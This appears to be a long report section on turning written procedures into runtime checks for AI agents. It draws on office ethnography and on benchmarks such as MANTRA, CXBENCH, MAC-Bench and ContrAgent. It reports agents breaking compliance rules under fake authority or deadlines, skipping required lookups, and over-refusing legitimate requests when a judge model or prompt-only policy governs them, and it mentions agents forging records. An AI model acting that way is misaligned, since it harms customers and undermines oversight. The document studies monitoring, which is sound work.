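A supplier sent an overdue invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order, but the order document was missing. The receiving record showed that all eight items had arrived, but the paid file held invoices for only items 3 and 8. According to these records, the company still owed for six items, yet the supplier said paying for items 6 and 7 would settle the account.

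The clerk and her supervisor agreed that there must be another payment, for items 1, 2, 4 and 5. He searched the folder of past payments while she went back through the documents. The supplier had told her that the number on the overdue invoice marked it as the third for this order. The invoices for items 3 and 8 would be the other two, so there might not be another bill to find. Then she noticed that the invoice for item 8 was only a second page. It charged $156 for that item but $117 in tax, far too much for the item alone. The missing first page must have listed items 1, 2, 4 and 5, so the company had already paid for them. That would also explain why their packing slips were with this invoice.

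The supervisor told the clerk to phone the supplier and offer to pay for items 6 and 7 in exchange for page one. According to Suchman, the office paid as though the record were complete, then filled in the documents. She considers this practice central to record-keeping.

Suchman concludes that standard procedures state "what things should come to, and not necessarily how they should arrive there". In this office, the required result is a file that an outside auditor could open at any time to see what the company had ordered, received and paid for. The seven steps produce this file when all goes well, but when something goes wrong, the staff have to work out what happened and then make the record show it. She doesn't regard this as faking, because putting the record in order is how the staff account for having followed the procedure.

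### Telling a repaired record from a forged one

The rules derived from the invoice tree would have rejected this payment. They require a purchase order before any match and a match before any payment, and nobody could find the order. The rejection would have been a false alarm, because the goods had arrived and the company owed the money.

A check could instead ignore the order of events and inspect the finished file. It would accept this payment, but it would also accept a file in which a dishonest clerk had typed page one herself, or in which an AI agent had generated a plausible purchase order. To tell these files apart, a check needs to know where each document came from and when it arrived:

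| Evidence | Repaired record | Forged record |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the missing page | The supplier sends it | Whoever made the payment supplies it |
| Receiving department's own record | Lists the same goods | Lists different goods, or none |
| Amounts | Both pages add up to the earlier payment | May also add up, if the forger is careful |
| Date of filing | Openly later than the payment | Altered to look earlier |
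| Explanation | Someone recorded the gap before paying | None until an auditor asks |

Records from the supplier and the receiving department are the most useful, as long as the agent can't write to them. Both had copies of the missing order, so their records could also have solved that problem.

A specification could then allow an exception:

G(pay → O match ∨ O exception)

G(exception → F[30 days] document)

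Here "exception" means a supervisor's approval that names the missing document and gives a reason for paying without it. "Document" means that the document has arrived from outside the accounts department. A program can use the first formula to block a payment, but it can use the second only to raise an alarm after 30 days. The program also can't judge the supervisor's reason. In Suchman's case the reason was based on an odd amount of tax, which nobody is likely to have written a rule about in advance.

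### The office-automation debate

Suchman argued against computer scientists who hoped to automate offices by specifying office procedures as steps for a machine to execute. She traced their view to Taylor, who separated the planning of work from its execution. Schmidt's *Of maps and scripts* (1999) quotes a 1984 article in which Suchman and Eleanor Wynn argued that such procedures leave out the problems people solve when doing office tasks. They meant to point out work that designers had overlooked, not to criticize the procedures.

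In *On Supporting the Use of Procedures in Office Work*, Fikes and Henderson (1980) retell an example that Wynn had found at Xerox, which sold paper and toner for its copiers by phone. The order form had a field for the copier's address, but one customer's copier was on an ocean-going barge. The order clerk wrote down a phone number instead, with a note to call it when the delivery was about to go out. The billing clerk then needed to know whether to charge California sales tax, so he phoned and learned that the barge would be in California. Finally, the shipping clerk phoned for the actual address.

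Fikes and Henderson argued that no analyst, however thorough, can foresee every situation, because anything may become relevant to an office. They wanted office software to store the goal of each step and the intended use of its result. If a worker switched to a plan that the software didn't contain, it could still monitor whether the goals were met.

This is good advice for anyone writing checks. The barge order would have failed a rule that the address field must contain an address, but it would have passed two rules based on how staff use the address: the supplies need a delivery address before they leave, and the billing clerk needs to know the state before working out the tax. An analyst has to find those uses, and one who interviewed only the order clerk would have missed the tax rule, because the order clerk apparently didn't know that the billing clerk relied on the field.

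Fikes and Henderson also claim that office work in general is not routine, but the copier on a barge is weak evidence for this, because most copiers stay in one place. The proportion of unusual cases matters a great deal to a company using an AI agent, because the agent can hand an order to a person if only one in a thousand needs improvisation, but the company hasn't automated much of the work if one in five does.

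Rouncefield, Hughes and colleagues (1994), in *Working with "Constant Interruption"*, studied a training centre's booking office with a manager and three secretaries. The standard procedure for an enquiry was to fill in a form, check which rooms were free, look up the rates the client had paid before, and copy the details onto several other forms. Staff could rarely complete it without interruption, because customers kept phoning or ringing the bell at the front desk. A trace of the office's work would mix steps from many bookings, so checking whether staff followed the procedure would require tracking each booking separately.

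The secretaries also knew things that the forms did not record. One form listed 20 people, but a secretary doubted the figure because the client usually brought 15. A check that compared the room booking with the form would wrongly flag a booking for 15 by the secretary and pass an agent's booking for 20. The secretary could be wrong this time, so the best rule might be to ask the client whenever the number differs from the usual one.

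By then researchers had begun to question the methods of analysis too. *Procedures for Office Analysis* (1986), a critical review, notes that office automation had often failed to deliver its promised benefits, and proposes requiring a method's descriptions to be reliable and valid.

### The Coordinator

Another way to make office work checkable is to have people label what they are doing. *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes the Coordinator, a commercial message system of the 1980s that did this for requests and promises. The sender of a request chose "Request" from a menu, typed any text, and could add dates for a reply and for completion. The recipient could promise, decline or make a counter-offer. A recipient who promised would later report that the work was done, and the sender would either declare it satisfactory or send it back.

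The software listed overdue promises using only the labels and dates, without interpreting the text. In effect it had a small behavioral specification for conversations, with a defined set of moves at each point. Winograd acknowledges that people leave moves out. If a sender says nothing for a while, the other party may assume they are satisfied, and the two may disagree about whether the work meets the request. A check that required an explicit declaration for every finished job would therefore raise false alarms.

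In *Do Categories Have Politics?*, Suchman (1993) objected that The Coordinator imposed its designers' categories on people who already had their own ways of dealing with each other. She called it a technology of accountability because it produced a record that colleagues could later use to hold each other to account. She also cited field reports that users adopted some parts of the system and ignored others.

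Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the example of his grandfather, who at first kept his business's takings in his pocket. As the firm grew, he needed systematic accounts, and a company with thousands of employees and suppliers couldn't operate without them. Winograd agreed that explicit labels suit some workplaces better than others, and reported that they had succeeded much more in managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. This is plausible, but it is a designer's account of his own product and includes no measurements.

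An AI agent can label its own actions with little effort and no resentment, but Suchman's objection still applies to the people who work with it, such as a manager who must choose from a menu each time the agent needs approval. If no option matches what the manager means, the label will be wrong, and so will any check that relies on it.

### A workflow system in three print shops

An imposed process can also distort the records an analyst might use to learn how the work is done. Bowers, Button and Sharrock, in *Workflow From Within and Without*, studied three print shops that a British company ran for a government department. The contract required a system that recorded the work as it happened, so operators had to log the start and end of each process on keypads. The system was built on the assumption that every job was registered before it began, one operator carried out each process, and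 nobody did two things at once.

Bowers and colleagues found that print workers had habits that kept the work flowing. They started urgent jobs before the order form arrived. An operator would set a long copying job running and scan the next few jobs in the meantime. Sometimes three people shared a big job, and they then had to decide which of them the system would show as working while the other two appeared idle.

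The London shop tried to log everything using the system's own workarounds. One of these grouped small jobs and divided the materials equally among them, so a job printed entirely on white paper could be recorded as using 0.09 sheets of blue. The staff worked overtime every week. In six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after the system had been down for three days. The two northern shops did not use the keypads. They made notes on paper, and one administrator entered everything at the end of the day or the next morning.

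An analyst who derived rules from the northern logs would probably conclude that printers do one thing at a time and never share a job. Checks based on those rules would forbid the overlapping work that kept the shops running. The paint company's purchasing records call for the same caution because they show what staff entered, which may differ from what they did. Automatic logging avoids this problem for an agent's tool calls, but the agent may still rely on records that people reconstructed.

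Bowers and colleagues think a system that gives the department a record of what it is paying for can be reasonable if the printing company expects the extra work and includes it in the price. They don't conclude that the department was wrong to want such a record.

### Maps and scripts

In a 1987 book, Suchman compared plans to maps, which help travellers find their way but don't control their movements. Many researchers came to see all office procedures this way. Schmidt argues that the accounting case can't support that generalization, because the clerk and supervisor were recovering from a breakdown, and Suchman did not study how they used the seven steps on an ordinary invoice. Schmidt also warns observers against reading procedures more literally than the staff do. If the clerks never took the seven steps as complete instructions, an observer who counts every difference from them as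 a departure is applying a standard the staff don't use.

He thinks some procedures are more like scripts, which specify what to do next. A pilot's checklist is one, since the crew must perform each item once and in order, though Degani and Wiener saw that crews don't always do so. His main example is Repro Equipment, a factory that used *kanban* cards to coordinate cabinet production. When workers finished using a container of parts, its card went back to whoever made those parts and served as an order for another batch. The operator who received the card normally made the batch without considering whether to. The number of cards and the size of each batch already reflected how thousands of parts depended on one another, which no operator could work out alone.

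The system coped badly with big swings in demand. If it called for a part that nobody would need for months while a rush order was waiting, a forklift driver might keep the card in his back pocket for a while. When managers learned of this they were delighted, and the chief executive said that without these workers the company would have "gone bust a long time ago". Schmidt points out that the workers changed the script temporarily rather than abandoning it, and the usual rules applied again once the card was back in circulation.

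Whether a check allows a worker to delay a batch by pocketing the card depends on the check's exact wording. The rule G(card → F batch) requires every card to lead eventually to a batch, so it allows the delay. A version with a two-day deadline might not. The workers also sometimes ordered parts before the card was free, which would violate a rule against making anything without a card. For an agent, the safest equivalent of pocketing a card is an explicit "hold" action that records a reason and expires after a set time.

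Schmidt also describes programmers at Foss Electric, a Danish maker of instruments for testing milk, who wrote a script for their own work. They had always worked alone or in pairs until 11 of them had to write a single system, which grew to about 200,000 lines of code. They lost track of the state of the project and nearly gave up on their design goals. To regain control, they introduced a form for reporting faults. Whoever found a fault described it on the form. Three designers decided which part of the program was responsible, how serious the fault was and when it should be fixed. The form then went to the programmer in charge of that part, who fixed the fault and told the person combining the parts. Everyone could check a binder of copies to see which faults were outstanding.

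This case helps to explain why developers accept a defined process. The project had become too big to coordinate by talking. Schmidt doesn't report how often the programmers skipped the form or filled it in late, so the case offers little evidence of how they departed from the process once they had it. The team behind the booking website could measure its own departures by counting the unreviewed changes in the repository, then asking the programmers to explain them.

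According to Schmidt, a procedure works as a map or a script depending on how well people can work out the dependencies between tasks in advance. A procedure can also change roles, as the seven steps may have done when the purchase order went missing. An analyst should block an agent only for breaking a script, and use maps as guidance or as a source of tests on the result. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happened to the last person who ignored the rule. A clerk who paid £6,000 without the manager's approval would be in trouble, but nobody would care if she opened the delivery record before the order.

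### One site at a time

Suchman called her study suggestive rather than exhaustive, but one legitimate payment that broke the usual sequence is enough to refute the claim that every acceptable payment follows it. Her transcript also records the clerk's reasoning about the tax, which a log would have left out.

A single case can't show how common such payments are. Suchman analyzed one episode, which she chose because it was revealing, and Rouncefield and colleagues spent only four days in the office they studied. Neither study gives a false-alarm rate for any rule. Schmidt also notes that people who share a room can settle things by talking, so studies of small groups may understate how much a large organisation depends on its written procedures. His example of the cards comes from one factory, though one example is enough to show that not every procedure is a map.

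The paint company's records have the opposite weakness, because they cover a huge number of orders but seldom explain anything unusual. An analyst writing rules for the invoice agent could combine the two approaches by running draft rules on a year of payments, drawing a random sample of those the rules reject, and reviewing each with the clerk who handled it. The analyst could also sit with the clerks while they deal with new cases. Random selection matters because observers who choose their own cases tend to pick memorable ones like the barge.

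## AI agents tested and constrained by written procedures

Suchman's accounting clerks worked from a procedure that covered only part of their job. Researchers who test AI agents usually start from a similar text. They turn a manual, company policy or regulation into checks and run agents against them. None of the studies below began with a task analysis or observation of people at work, so they can't show whether the text describes the work properly. They test the third link of the chain, from description to check, and some also test the fourth, whether checks improve an agent's conduct.

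### Writing the checks twice

Turning a long manual into checks by hand takes a lot of time, and a language model that does it will make mistakes. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MANTRA*, describe a way to catch some of them. A language model expresses the same passages of the manual in two different forms, and a program looks for contradictions between the two:

1. Software splits the manual into passages, and the language model links those that refer to one another.
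2. From a few of these passages, the language model makes up a specific request for an agent, with names, quantities and a starting situation.
3. It writes checks for that request. A check can require a tool call, forbid one, or set the order of two calls.
4. Separately, it writes a "world model" of the same passages. For each tool, this states what must be true before a call and what becomes true after it, rather like the conditions that CATS stored for pilots' actions.
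5. A solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical formulas, searches sequences of up to 16 calls for disagreements between the checks and the world model.

If a sequence passes all the checks but breaks a condition in the world model, the checks may be too loose to catch a violation. If a check rejects a sequence that the world model allows, that check may be too strict and raise false alarms. Because the world model can also be wrong, a language model selects what to repair, and the solver searches again. After five rounds, a person can settle whatever remains.

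One of the manuals covers office hardware and lets an agent order new equipment only if the warehouse has none. In one test, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. The first version of the checks required the agent to look up the stock and assign a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, but it didn't specify which step came first. The solver found a sequence that assigned the worker first. This sequence passed the checks but violated the world model, which allowed an assignment only after a lookup. The repair added a rule that the lookup must come before the assignment.

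The repaired rule, as Anand and colleagues give it, is still rather loose because it requires only some lookup before some assignment. An agent that assigned a worker, looked up the stock and then assigned a second worker would satisfy it, unless another check limited the number of assignments. A rule like those for the invoice task, G(assign → O lookup), would reject this sequence because it applies to every assignment.

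The solver also can't find an error that both versions share. Anand and colleagues read all the test cases that passed and found none in which the language model had invented the same rule in both versions. That is reassuring about invented rules but less so about missing ones. If a company's manual never mentions paying an invoice twice, neither version is likely to forbid it, and the solver will find no contradiction.

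The language model generated 703 test cases, of which 285 were kept in the final benchmark. They come from six domains. Three are airline, retail and telecoms policies from an existing benchmark, and a fourth is a cabin safety manual of more than 16,000 words, for which the researchers built 148 tools. The other two are an invented manual for office operations and a fan-written guide to working as a doctor in a video game.

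### What the agents skipped

Six language models attempted each of the 285 tasks five times, and none complied very reliably. They were mostly small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the strongest current models would probably do better. In 76 per cent of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent never made a required call, and in 20 per cent it made a forbidden one. Only 2 per cent failed because the agent made the right calls in the wrong order.

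Most of the missing calls were lookups. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order. The best model looked up the customer, the order and both items, found that the order could no longer be changed, and rightly left it alone in all five attempts. Two smaller models looked up the order, immediately tried to change it, and failed every time.

These percentages count checks, not runs, and one skipped lookup can fail several checks. Ordering errors make up a small share partly because a call that never happened can't be scored as out of order. Some skipped lookups may be harmless, for instance if an earlier result already contained the information. The researchers compared the checks with the manuals, not with the judgement of people who do these jobs, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

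In the airline, retail and telecoms tasks, the most common forbidden call was a transfer to a human colleague. Under the policies, agents were supposed to handle these requests themselves. So an agent that is always allowed to hand a case to a person could do so too often. A company could allow every handover and count the unnecessary ones instead of treating them as violations.

### Finishing the task while breaking the procedure

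Early benchmarks for written procedures mainly measured whether agents could complete them. For *SOP-Bench*, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) created 1,811 tasks across ten industries, with work such as patient registration, aircraft inspection and the classification of dangerous goods. A language model wrote the procedures and tools, and people checked them. The researchers made some of the procedures harder by adding irrelevant detail and nearly identical tools. An agent that only called tools completed 27 per cent of the tasks on average, and one that also reasoned in writing between calls completed 48 per cent. These figures date from June 2025, and models have improved much since then.

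Nandi and colleagues also reproduce part of a real SOP for registering patients at a Texas clinic. Two steps require staff to verify the patient's insurance, but neither explains how, and it isn't clear why there are two. Staff who know the clinic can probably work out what to do. Someone writing checks for an agent from the text alone would have to guess whether one verification is enough.

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often an agent reaches the right result without following the required procedure. It tests seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. In one task, a customer reports an account error by phone. If the bank wants written confirmation, a US regulation requires it to tell the customer during the call and give an address. Two agents can file identical disputes even if only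 one gave this notice.

The researchers turned regulations into 53 rules and graded the outcome and the process separately. Fixed rules checked matters such as the order of events and the agent's permissions. A language model judged what the agent had told the customer. The 840 runs came out as follows:

| Result | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | 258 | 31% |
| Right outcome, but the process broke a fixed rule | 137 | 16% |
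| Right outcome, but the judging model alone found a fault in the process | 329 | 39% |
| Right outcome and right process | 116 | 14% |

Four out of five successful runs therefore had a fault in the process. The best model got both the result and the process right in only 22 per cent of its runs. But fixed rules caught fewer than a third of the faulty successes, and the rest depend on a language model's judgement. An expert reviewed 120 runs to help adjust that judge. On those runs, the judge's percentages work out at four false alarms and ten missed violations, so it was slightly too lenient. It could be less accurate on new runs. Yu and colleagues note that failing one of their rules doesn't establish that an agent broke the law.

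The totals can depend heavily on a few rules. In most of the tests, the agent prepared a form, and separate software submitted it once the customer had confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 submitted forms itself, its share of fully correct runs fell from 21 per cent to under 1 per cent. The figure was 18 per cent after the researchers removed the checks on how the agent submits a form, so those checks accounted for nearly all of the apparent drop.

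*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) applied 37 rules to recorded customer-service runs from the benchmark that supplied MANTRA's airline, retail and telecoms policies. Claude 3.7 got the right outcome in all four attempts at 25 to 60 per cent of the tasks, depending on the domain, but it completed no task four times without breaking a rule. The main reason was a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn, which 97 to 99 per cent of its successful runs broke. Excluding that rule, the model completed 59, 26 and 19 per cent of the tasks in the three domains four times with no violation.

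A figure for "runs that broke a rule" is hard to interpret unless someone has first asked what each rule prevents, as an analyst should for each ordering of steps in an HTA, because some violations matter much more than others. A customer would hardly notice whether a message and a tool call came in the same turn, but would certainly notice a refund to the wrong account. Weighting the rules by the harm they prevent, as Elkoussy and Perez's scoring method allows, would help.

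### Agents under pressure

Like people, language models bend rules when a boss insists or a deadline is close. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark with 847 rules taken from data-protection laws, the EU's AI Act and security standards. Language models built 4,128 scenarios from these rules, with simulated databases and file systems. They also rewrote the requests to pressure the agent, for example by claiming to be the chief executive, setting a tight deadline, appealing to the agent's sympathy or being deliberately vague.

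Compliance here means 100 per cent minus the share of the applicable rules that the agent broke, weighted by severity. These are the averages and ranges for six models:

| Pressure | Average compliance | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 94–99% |
| Personal appeal | 68% | 52–87% |
| Deadline | 62% | 46–82% |
| Vague instructions | 59% | 39–87% |
| Claim of authority | 48% | 30–79% |

When Zhao and colleagues combined authority with a deadline, 12 models still completed between 82 and 98 per cent of their tasks, but their compliance was between 18 and 52 per cent. GPT-5 completed 98 per cent with 35 per cent compliance. Because the study averages success and compliance separately, it doesn't show how many of the successful runs broke a rule. Many of the models are also old. Still, the result is a reason not to test an agent only with polite, ordinary requests.

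Compliance also depended on how the agents were arranged. A single GPT-4o agent reached 72 per cent compliance under combined pressure. When several GPT-4o agents divided the work under a coordinator, they completed more tasks but compliance was 39 per cent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that each agent concentrated on its own part and none considered the whole policy.

This kind of persuasion doesn't work on a fixed check. If the invoice agent may pay £6,000 only after an approval from the manager's own account, an email that appears to come from the chief executive doesn't satisfy the rule, however urgent it sounds. If the chief executive is allowed to make exceptions, a recorded approval like the one suggested for Suchman's missing order would mean the agent doesn't have to decide whether to believe the email.

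### How many rules can a program enforce?

A program can block a violation only if someone has stated the rule precisely, and most benchmarks for agent safety and security don't state their rules that way. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University, reviewed 80 of these benchmarks. In 61 per cent, the agent received no safety or security rules, and the designers expected it to use common sense. Another 24 per cent gave only general goals, such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill", without defining "unsafe". Only seven of the 80 stated requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions.

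General goals can also lead to inconsistent grading. In a benchmark for sales software, one task required the agent to refuse, on privacy grounds, to answer a question about whether a potential customer was worth pursuing. Another task required it to answer a nearly identical question, so no single rule could satisfy both.

Hong and colleagues then examined individual requirements in three benchmarks, which cover airline customer service, an in-car voice assistant and medical records. The medical records benchmark had no safety policy, so they had language models write one, partly with an automated hazard analysis. A program could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements, or 74 per cent. The share was 82 per cent for the airline, 94 per cent for the car and 60 per cent for the medical records.

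Nearly all of the 93 requirements needed only simple measures. The most common was to check a tool call's arguments before running the call, for example by confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others were to reject badly formed calls, to have software ask the customer for confirmation, and to show a fixed message after an action. Only five needed temporal logic or a way to track where information came from.

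This suggests that much of the machinery for handling rules about time is unnecessary in such work if the database keeps a good record of the current state. The same is true of the invoice task if something reliable marks each invoice as ready to pay.

The requirements that a program could not enforce were mostly of four kinds:

- **Manner.** The medical assistant must stay neutral and avoid giving its own medical judgement.
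- **Made-up information.** The airline agent must not tell customers anything that didn't come from them or from its tools.
- **The order of a conversation.** The airline agent must obtain the customer's details first and the details of the trip second.
- **Common sense.** The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and somebody has to decide what counts as asking.

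MANTRA easily checks the order of tool calls, but a rule about order is on this list because an agent can collect these details in conversation, where a program can't reliably tell which sentence asked for what. Hong and colleagues suggest dividing the work between two agents, so that the second starts only when the first has the customer's details. For compensation, they suggest blocking the offer until the customer types exactly the word "compensation". A program could check this, but it would raise a false alarm for a customer who asked for a voucher instead.

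The figure of 74 per cent is much higher than the result in *CXBENCH*, where fixed rules caught fewer than a third of the faulty successes, but the two measure different things. Hong and colleagues counted requirements, while Yu and colleagues counted runs that broke them. A few requirements that only a language model can judge may account for most violations. The regulations in *CXBENCH* also deal largely with what the agent says to customers, which fixed rules are worst at checking.

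### Does blocking get in the way?

The third part of the Carnegie Mellon study ran agents with and without blocking. In every case the agent had the full policy in its instructions. Without blocking, it often broke enforceable requirements anyway:

| Benchmark and model | Runs with a violation, without blocking | Task success without blocking | Task success with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
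| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Blocking necessarily reduced violations of these requirements to zero, because the same rules defined the violations. Task success did not fall. The gains were statistically significant for the in-car assistant and the medical records, but not for the airline, where there were only 50 tasks and the gains could easily be due to chance. When simulated users tried to trick the medical agent into breaking a rule, it broke one in 62 per cent of runs without blocking, so the rules matter even more with hostile users.

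Hong and colleagues looked at the traces for an explanation. A blocked call returned a message identifying which requirement the agent had broken and why. The agent could try something else, whereas without the block it would have finished with the wrong result. This fits Elkoussy and Perez's earlier finding that several models did badly when repeated violations ended the run, since an agent needs both the reason for a refusal and a chance to recover.

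The unchanged success rate is also indirect evidence that the rules raised few serious false alarms, but it isn't proof, because the benchmarks' tasks and answers assume much the same policies as the rules. If an airline's policy wrongly denied refunds to some passengers, an agent that followed it could still get a perfect score.

### Contracts, prompts and a second model

A company that doesn't want to write fixed rules can put the procedure in the agent's instructions or have a second language model review each action. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo compared both approaches with their own system, ContrAgent.

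ContrAgent stores each rule as a "contract" with an assumption, which states what the agent's surroundings must supply, and a guarantee, which states what the agent must then do. For example, a contract could assume that the company's policy service gives correct information about authorisation, and guarantee that the agent issues refunds only after approval and only up to $42. If the agent proposes a refund of $50 after approval, ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs. If the policy service fails, the report attributes the failure to a broken assumption, not to the agent.

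A language model helps translate a policy into temporal logic, and people review the result. Each contract then compiles into a small program that checks the trace one action at a time, without using a language model.

The comparison used SOPBench, which is a different benchmark from *SOP-Bench*. SOPBench covers seven customer-service settings, including a bank, a library and a university. The written procedure permits some requests and forbids others. "Success" below is the share of permitted requests that the agent completed, and "safety" is the share of forbidden requests that it did not carry out. The agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, tested on 40 tasks in each setting.

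| Arrangement | Success | Safety | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the instructions | 64% | 94% | 0.9 seconds |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 seconds |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 seconds |

The instructions and the second model both prevented most forbidden actions, but partly by refusing legitimate requests. Longer procedures made this worse. With ten or more constraints, an agent that had the procedure in its instructions completed only 18 per cent of permitted requests, while one under ContrAgent completed all of them. A weaker version of Gemini with the procedure in its instructions had a safety score of only 45 per cent. With ContrAgent its safety score was 98 per cent, although its success was lower.

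These results strongly favour fixed rules, but the test suited them. SOPBench supplies each procedure as an explicit tree of conditions, and the researchers built the contracts from that tree, so they avoided most of the difficulty of interpreting a policy. A better prompt for the second model might also have rejected fewer legitimate calls. Two of the three researchers work for Sponsio Labs, and ContrAgent grew out of that company's software.

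Xiao and colleagues also measured ContrAgent's false alarms and missed violations, which few other studies do. They replayed recorded SOPBench runs by 23 models. For 19 of the models, the contracts rejected fewer than 1 per cent of the acceptable runs, and the highest rate for any model was 4.5 per cent. However, the contracts caught only about 75 per cent of the 5,435 unacceptable runs. The researchers attribute the misses to requirements that the contracts did not cover, not to the software misreading the trace.

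For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test, the contracts caught only 55 per cent of the unacceptable recorded runs. This is hard to reconcile with a safety score of 98 per cent. One possible reason is that the agent in the live test had not seen the procedure and so probably broke many rules in obvious ways, while the recorded runs may contain subtler violations. The replay shows that a set of contracts can raise very few false alarms and still miss many unacceptable runs, even when the procedure is available as a tree of conditions.

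### The kind of work these tests cover

Researchers have mostly tested agents on work with few tools and rules that were already written down. The Carnegie Mellon review includes seven benchmarks with verifiable requirements, and all seven state those requirements in advance. Five of them have rules that apply across tasks, and all five test agents with a narrow job, which in four cases is customer service. General-purpose agents usually start without such a list of rules. MAC-Bench includes software development, but only security and deployment rules.

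MANTRA's selection method also favours clear manuals. MANTRA discarded test cases that still had contradictions after five rounds of repair, which it found mainly where the manual was ambiguous. The 285 remaining tasks therefore probably contain fewer confusing passages than the manuals do. An agent in a real accounts department would also have to handle invoices to which the policy doesn't clearly apply.

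The benchmarks' tools were also unusually permissive. Hong and colleagues were surprised that the airline tools would cancel a flight the passenger had already taken. A real reservation system might well refuse this request from anyone. Some of the benefit of blocking in these experiments may therefore come from ordinary safeguards that a careful company's software would already have.

More fundamentally, these tests treat the written policy as the standard of good conduct. Suchman's clerk and the reactor crews who sensibly continued past the "stable or increasing" step would both have failed such a test.

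Experienced staff could supply some of the missing rules. In the medical benchmark, Hong and colleagues judged that a program could enforce 34 of the requirements, but they left out ten because they lacked the necessary medical knowledge, such as the right units for different drugs. A short interview with a hospital pharmacist might have given them enough information to write some of those checks.

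## People and AI agents doing the same tasks

A pharmacist's advice about the right units for a drug applies equally to a person and an AI agent, but advice about how to do a job may not. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić et al., 2026) points out that an employer choosing between human candidates can take basic perception and reasoning for granted. An AI system may know more facts than any of the candidates and still lack an elementary ability. Task analysts also take basic abilities for granted when they describe human work. A hierarchical task analysis can list the step "read the total on the bill" without further detail, because a clerk who can't make out the total will tell somebody.

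Several research groups have given people and AI agents the same tasks and compared how each did them. The results matter for the third link of the chain, from description to check, because checks based on how clerks work will raise false alarms if competent agents work differently.

### Sixteen tasks and 112 recordings

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, is the broadest comparison. It used 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, including matching invoices, checking attendance records, writing a job description and designing a company's web page. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task using any software they liked, which gave 48 recordings. Four agents also did every task, which gave another 64. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source OpenHands,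 one running on GPT-4o and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.

The recordings were hard to compare in their raw form. A person's averaged 5,831 mouse and keyboard actions, or 981 after the researchers merged runs of key presses and scrolls. An agent's averaged 34, partly because an agent can type a whole file in one action. Wang and colleagues therefore turned each recording into a workflow, a tree of steps with a goal for each:

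1. A program compares each screenshot with the next and starts a new segment where the picture changes sharply, for instance when the worker switches from a browser to a code editor.
2. A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, merges neighbouring segments that belong together. Adjusting column widths and putting the header row in bold both become part of formatting a sheet.
3. The same model writes a goal for each segment, groups the segments into larger steps, and writes goals for those, until it reaches the whole task.

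The result looks like an HTA without the plans. It records the order of one worker's actions but not the conditions under which the worker would have acted differently.

To validate the workflows, the researchers had the same model judge whether each step's actions fitted its goal and whether the step was distinct from its neighbours. The model judged that the actions fitted the goal in 93 per cent of people's steps and 96 per cent of agents' steps, and that 84 per cent of people's steps and 98 per cent of agents' steps were distinct. Its verdicts agreed fairly well with those of human judges (Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when perfect, was 0.64 for fit and 0.78 for distinctness). But the test of fit was lenient, because the researchers told the model to accept any step whose actions attempted to make progress towards the goal, and even a step with no recorded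 actions.

### The same stages by different means

The model then paired the steps of human and agent workflows, and the researchers corrected the pairs by hand. These are the main results:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| High-level steps that people and agents shared | 83.0% |
| Shared steps that came in the same order | 99.8% |
| Agents' use of programs to do the work | 93.8% |
| Finer steps that agents shared with people who used programs | 34.9% |
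| Finer steps that agents shared with people who did not | 7.1% |

In one task, workers had to analyze some data and present the results. People cleaned the data in Excel or a programming notebook and made the slides in PowerPoint or a similar tool. The agents followed much the same stages but wrote code for nearly everything, even design, which people mostly did by browsing templates and moving things around on a canvas. An appendix lists the agents' use of programs as 100 per cent. The lower figure given elsewhere may reflect runs in which an agent got stuck looking for files before it reached the main work.

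The appendix also reports that people and agents in general shared 74.6 per cent of their steps, while agents that reached the end of the task shared 84.4 per cent with people who used no AI. The headline figure of 83.0 per cent therefore seems to describe the more successful agents. Two people doing the same task shared 83.5 per cent of their steps, so those agents resembled people about as much as people resembled one another.

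This suggests that specifications for agents may be able to reuse people's goals and the order of those goals, but not their methods and operators. In the invoice example, the upper part of the tree would still apply, including the rule that the agent must compare the documents before paying, but a GOMS model of how a clerk fills in the payment form would not.

Even the HTA rules would need changes near the bottom of the tree. Suppose an agent compares a month's 300 invoices with their orders by running one script. The trace would contain a single tool call, so all 300 matches would fail the rule that every match needs an earlier comparison of each line. The feedback test that repeats the comparison on the stored documents would still work. The analyst would also have to reconsider the cost of failure, because a script that misreads a decimal comma could get every invoice from the same supplier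 wrong, while a clerk who makes that mistake gets one invoice wrong.

### Reasons for caution

People and agents may have gone through the same stages partly because they had the same instructions. The presentation task told workers to clean, analyze and visualize the data and then make slides and a script, so anyone who did as told would follow that order. It is also hard to make slides about an analysis before doing it. The 99.8 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about orderings that the instructions leave open, such as whether to look up a supplier before or after comparing the documents.

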